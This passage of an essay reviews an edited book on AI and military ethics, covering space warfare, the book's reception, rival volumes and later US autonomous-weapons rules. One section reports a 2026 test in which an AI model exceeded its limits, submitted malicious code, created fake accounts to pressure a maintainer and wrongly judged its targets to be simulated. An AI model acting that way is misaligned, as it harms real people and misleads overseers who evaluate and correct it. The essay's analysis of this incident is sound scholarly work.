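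The index suggests which assumptions he may have in mind. It lists mutual dependence, asteroid mining, solar power stations in orbit and "supreme emergency", the idea that a community facing destruction may break the rules that protect civilians. Such emergencies are rare on Earth, but everyone in a Mars settlement would depend on the same air supply, so any serious attack could threaten the whole community. Its leaders could then claim a supreme emergency in almost every war, and the rules would rarely protect civilians. Discrimination between soldiers and civilians would also be harder, because both would breathe the same air.

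Robots make this worse because they do not need air. A robotic force could open a hole in a settlement and keep fighting, while the people inside could not fight back in the same way. A common defence of killing in war is that soldiers threaten one another, but it applies poorly when one side risks only equipment. Drones have already raised that problem on Earth, so it is not unique to space.

Abney's other concern is dual-use technology. A machine that can move an asteroid to mine it might also be able to aim it at a city. His case for rethinking the rules seems weaker here. Chemical plants can also make weapons, and people have dealt with that through inspections and treaties while keeping the same moral rules. His argument is most convincing for settlements, which do not exist yet.

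### A later comparison: what a model said and what it did

A test in July 2026 showed how much an AI model's conduct can differ from what it says about morality. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards against hacking were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended limits of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations.

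AISI (2026) reports that, in the worst case, the AI system submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code. AISI found that no real-world harm resulted.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then ran simulated versions of the test and questioned the model about them. The model often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. It also often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. They found similar results in models from other companies, though the results were particularly pronounced in Mythos 5.

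This does not refute Casebeer, because nobody had built Mythos 5 as an artificial conscience. The model could produce the right judgment when asked, but did not act on it. In Casebeer's terms, that looks like a failure of motivation, possibly mixed with one of sensitivity, since the model may not have identified its victims as real while it was attacking them. In the MINDWORKS podcast, he named motivation as one of the four parts, but when he explained what a machine would need, he replaced it with the ability to communicate, which Mythos 5 already had.

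To certify that a weapon has a conscience, an army would therefore have to watch what it does rather than ask what it thinks of killing civilians. But the targets on a firing range are dummies, so a weapon that behaved badly there might have correctly recognised a test, and one that behaved well might have done so for the wrong reasons. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. They also warn that invalid justifications could make models harder to monitor. This is a problem for the Cooperating System as well, because a machine that gives its unit bad reasons for its actions will mislead the people who are supposed to correct it.

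The same incident somewhat weakens Shanks Kaurin and Hart's position. Unlike a sword, the model found its own means to an end. It opened accounts in false names to win an argument, which was several steps removed from anything the testers had asked for, and it is close to literally true that it chose to do so. If Shanks Kaurin and Hart's conditions for moral agency include planning or acting without step-by-step instructions, their forecast that little would change soon was wrong.

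If the conditions for moral agency include consciousness or Erskine's reflexive autonomy, the incident is only weak evidence against Shanks Kaurin and Hart. They might even cite it in their favor, since a system that can state a moral reason and then ignore it does not seem to understand the reason. But people also do what they know to be wrong, and courts punish them more severely for having known. Shanks Kaurin and Hart would therefore have to show that the model's answers did not reflect that kind of knowledge. The model answered one way when questioned and acted another way, which gives them some support but does not prove their case.

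### The American rule on human judgment

In the podcast, Casebeer praised American doctrine for requiring a soldier's involvement in every decision to use force, but the actual rule is looser. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 permits autonomous weapons and requires "appropriate levels of human judgment." That phrase has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Tan (2026) writes in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means either.

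In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the requirement into law. According to the Arms Control Association, weapons would have to let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". They would also have to let people intervene or stop them, and record the data and logic behind each choice of target. A central repository would collect failures and near misses. The draft would ban the use of AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, but not for choosing nuclear targets.

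The committee's wording is close to Shanks Kaurin and Hart's view, since it leaves responsibility with people however much the machine does. The records would also provide some of the accountability that Demy wants. They would be less useful if the logic they preserved was as unreliable as the justifications Mythos 5 gave. Independent testing could reveal that, but the bill assigns the testing to an office that the Pentagon's budget request would cut by two-thirds.

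The armed forces are meanwhile preparing to use more of these weapons. On 30 September, Peniston (2026) reported in *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'* that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's 12th combatant command. Two months later, an internal memo set near-term deadlines for establishing it, Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The committee had recommended a command for robotics and autonomous systems, and had urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

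If an American drone destroyed the convoy and only the directive applied, investigators could ask whether the commander had exercised an appropriate level of human judgment in releasing the drone for two hours over a road near a town. He could reasonably reply that nobody had told him what level was appropriate.

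## How was the book received and used?

The *Naval War College Review*, the journal of the college where Masakowski had taught, published a warm review of the book in 2021. Few later writers on military AI seem to have used it. Masakowski moved on to a related subject, the manipulation of human judgment in war.

### Culora's review

In his review in the spring 2021 issue (pp. 164–166), Thomas Culora calls the book a "timely primer" on the moral, ethical and policy implications of AI. He thinks Masakowski's background in psychology and philosophy makes her "uniquely suited" to edit it. He calls her contributors a "clowder" (a group of cats) and notes that most of them trained in ethics or philosophy.

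He also writes that the book is ostensibly about technology, but "this is not a technological book." It does not explain, for example, how a targeting system learns to tell a lorry from a missile launcher. That is a drawback for some of the book's arguments. Demy worries about systems whose outputs nobody can predict or explain, but readers will find it hard to judge how serious that worry is without some idea of how engineers train and test such systems.

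Culora mentions the chapters on privacy, moral reasoning and space war. Casebeer's chapter, on building an artificial conscience, is the first he names among the "most engaging". He makes no criticism in his opening and closing paragraphs. He ends by writing that the book will matter most to national-security readers for its discussion of the "enduring nature" of these issues.

He was right that the issues would last. In June 2026 a Senate committee was still trying to settle in law who is responsible when a weapon picks its own target. But this is modest praise, because a book can discuss a lasting question without helping to answer it.

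"Primer" fits less well, because a primer usually teaches beginners what experts agree on, and these contributors disagree about whether a machine could ever be a moral agent. An officer who read only Casebeer would come away with a different view from one who read only Shanks Kaurin and Hart. The book may work better in a seminar, where students could read both and have a good argument, than as a first introduction.

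In those opening and closing paragraphs, Culora does not mention the race for dominance, the theme of the opening chapter. The description by the book's publisher, Emerald, gives the race more prominence. Emerald writes that the book "masterfully presents a vision" of networks of AI that defend and attack nations, and that it has done "a major service" to people interested in military technology. This praise is advertising, not a second favourable review.

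### How close was the reviewer?

Culora was a senior official at the College. The Naval War College Review's *Autumn 2020 Full Issue* (2020), which came out two issues before the review, lists him as dean of naval warfare studies, below the president and acting provost and above the journal's staff. The journal's two book review editors were Timothy Demy, who wrote chapter 3, and Brad Carter.

If Demy still had the post in spring 2021, he could have let Carter handle this book, and the masthead doesn't show who commissioned the review. Culora discloses Masakowski's connection to the College by mentioning her "recent professorship" there. His own connection is less obvious because the review, like the journal's other reviews, ends with only the reviewer's name.

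A dean's praise for a recent colleague's book is weaker evidence of its quality than a stranger's praise, even if both are sincere. None of this shows that he was biased, though. A college journal that never reviewed its own faculty's books would be less useful to its readers, and this one reviews outsiders' books too. Its autumn issue included a review of *The Kill Chain*, a book on high-tech warfare by Christian Brose, a former Senate staff member.

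The College's online archive lists Culora and Masakowski together as if they had written the review jointly, because it adds the book's author to the record of every review. Someone compiling Masakowski's publications from the archive could easily credit her with a review of her own book.

The review reached suitable readers, since the Naval War College Review goes mainly to American naval commands and officers, people with past or present ties to the College, and selected officials and libraries. Masakowski's was the only book on a new technology reviewed in that issue. The other six were history, biography or memoir.

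### A better-known book on the same subject

*AI at War* came out nine months after Masakowski's book and had similar connections. One of its editors, Sam Tangredi, held a chair in future warfare studies at the College and sat on the journal's editorial board. The other, George Galdorisi, was also a former Navy officer.

*AI at War* (Tangredi and Galdorisi, 2021) had more famous contributors than Masakowski's book. They included Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, and three admirals, one of whom had been NATO's supreme commander in Europe and another the director of the National Security Agency. The Naval Institute Press, which specialises in naval subjects, published *AI at War*.

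Tangredi's book was also much better value. It has 464 pages, according to a bookseller's listing, and cost $49.95. Culora gives 187 pages and a price of $99.99 for Masakowski's volume, about five times as much per page.

*AI at War* received at least three reviews outside the College. *AI at War* (2021), a review in the British journal The Naval Review, calls the book an "excellent collection", balanced and highly informative, and praises the editors for clarifying the vocabulary of AI in the first two chapters. Culora tells readers not to expect this technical groundwork from Masakowski's book. The Journal of Cyber Policy's *Book Review* describes *AI at War* as an "ambitious discussion" of how the American military is adopting AI.

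Garbee (2021) reviewed the book for the military history site Armchair General under the title *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Artificial Intelligence*. He begins with Vladimir Putin's 2017 remark that whoever leads in AI will lead the world. Tangredi and Galdorisi later made a similar case in another book, *Algorithms of Armageddon*. According to the Army War College's summary of a review by Boyce (2025), *Book Review*, the message of that later book is that America must master "the algorithms of war" to remain dominant.

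The argument of Masakowski's opening chapter was popular, but writers could make it without her book by drawing on Putin's remark or, later, on books by better-known authors. Her volume stood out for the number of philosophers among its contributors, which supports Culora's decision to recommend it for its discussion of ethics.

Some of the praise for *AI at War* is also less reliable because it came from another colleague. John Jackson, who held the College's chair in unmanned and robotic systems, called Tangredi and Galdorisi's book an "instant classic" in an endorsement written to help sell it. The outside reviews are better evidence that readers found the book useful, but they don't show whether its forecasts were right.

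### Who has cited it?

Web searches for Masakowski's volume, and for Casebeer's and Abney's chapters by name, found no works that cite them and no citation count. This is only weak evidence that the book was neglected, because such searches miss many theses and journal articles, and scholars may have cited a single chapter without naming the book prominently.

Masakowski had supervised papers in the College's EEMT programme, so papers written there might be expected to cite the book. Ross Coffey, an Army lieutenant colonel, submitted one on the ethics of autonomous weapons on 29 October 2021, fifteen months after the book came out. His adviser, Timothy Schultz, had supervised Peltz's paper with Masakowski. The bibliography of Coffey (2021), in *Ethics*, lists neither the book nor any of its chapters.

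Coffey starts from a March 2021 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the president. The commission judged that autonomous weapons could comply with the laws of war if a human commander or operator authorised their use and they were "properly designed and tested". Coffey objects that the commission wrote 747 pages without properly explaining what this authorisation or testing should involve. He argues that "proper" is partly an ethical word, so engineers cannot settle its meaning alone.

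He proposes giving ethical duties to seven kinds of people, from AI experts to the staff who buy the software. Developers should improve the automated estimates of harm to civilians. Tactical leaders should practise deciding when to trust a system, and strategic leaders should work out who is liable if it underperforms. The people who use the weapon remain accountable under the laws of war.

Coffey's scheme would have helped with the drone that mistakes a convoy of families for missile launchers. Shanks Kaurin and Hart's abstract leaves blame with people but doesn't divide it among them. Under Coffey's scheme, investigators could ask whether the developers had neglected the estimate of civilian harm, whether the commander had practised with the drone's mistakes as well as its successes, and whether anyone had decided before the patrol who would be liable. They still might not get an answer,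 because Coffey lists the duties of seven groups without ranking them, and each group can say that another made the decisive mistake.

It would also give Masakowski's students part of the rule they lacked when they asked about courts-martial. An officer who had seen a system's errors in training would have a better basis for overruling it, which would also help a court judge her decision.

Coffey even asks AI experts to develop "concepts of moral agency within machines", the subject of Casebeer's chapter. The book on that subject in his bibliography is Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen's *Moral Machines* (2009). He may not have known of Masakowski's volume, or may not have found it useful. Most of his sources are official documents, news stories and other material on the web, so he was less likely to use an expensive book with paywalled chapters.

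He did use an article by Tangredi, who argues that companies design commercial AI without expecting an enemy to deceive it. Coffey illustrates the danger with an example from the researchers Zachary Arnold and Helen Toner. Insurgents learn which patterns an AI system associates with friends and enemies. They paint the friendly pattern on the roofs of their own vehicles and the enemy pattern on public buses, then drive when the buses run. The system attacks the buses and lets the insurgents through.

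An artificial conscience would not prevent this. It might reason correctly about when to spare civilians and still kill the passengers because it had mistaken them for soldiers. In Casebeer's terms, moral sensitivity has to come before such reasoning, and here an enemy has corrupted that sensitivity. Range tests would reveal the weakness only if the testers tried to fool the weapon as cleverly as an enemy would.

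One student's bibliography doesn't show how influential the book was, even at the College. Some of its ideas may have spread through its contributors' later work instead. Casebeer later explained the artificial conscience on a podcast, and Giordano was still writing about human control of military AI in 2026.

### Masakowski on cognitive warfare

Masakowski returned to the control of information in a 2023 NATO report on cognitive warfare, whose first chapter she wrote with Janet Blatny of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment. The term covers attempts to disrupt or change people's decisions by exploiting how they think. The report described it as a combination of advanced technologies and knowledge of human behaviour, and proposed a plan for research into defences against it.

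*Towards a Framework of Science and Technological Competencies for Future NATO Operations*, the report that contains Blatny and Masakowski (2023), has a clearer official purpose than the 2020 book. It is meant to guide research and spending by NATO and its members. In the report, the group itself says that its work also "underpins" the alliance's long-term concept for warfighting and the Strategic Concept that NATO leaders adopted in Madrid in 2022. "Underpins" may mean little more than "supports", since the Strategic Concept came before the report.

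The new subject follows naturally from Masakowski's forecast that the next world war would depend on who controls information. It also complicates her assurance in the preface that people in and on the loop would keep AI safe for the moment, because an enemy who can change what those people believe doesn't have to remove them from the loop.

Coffey recounts a civilian case from 2019 in which criminals used AI to imitate the voice of a German chief executive and persuaded the head of a British subsidiary to send $243,000 to what he thought was a Hungarian supplier. Requiring a person to approve the payment did not prevent the fraud, because he did not know whom he was talking to.

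The same could happen to the officer on watch who has 90 seconds to decide whether an approaching aircraft is hostile. If an enemy has spent weeks feeding her command false reports of attacks by disguised airliners, she may consider the evidence, give her approval and fire on a real airliner. More time might not save the passengers unless she used it to check the reports against a source the enemy had not reached.
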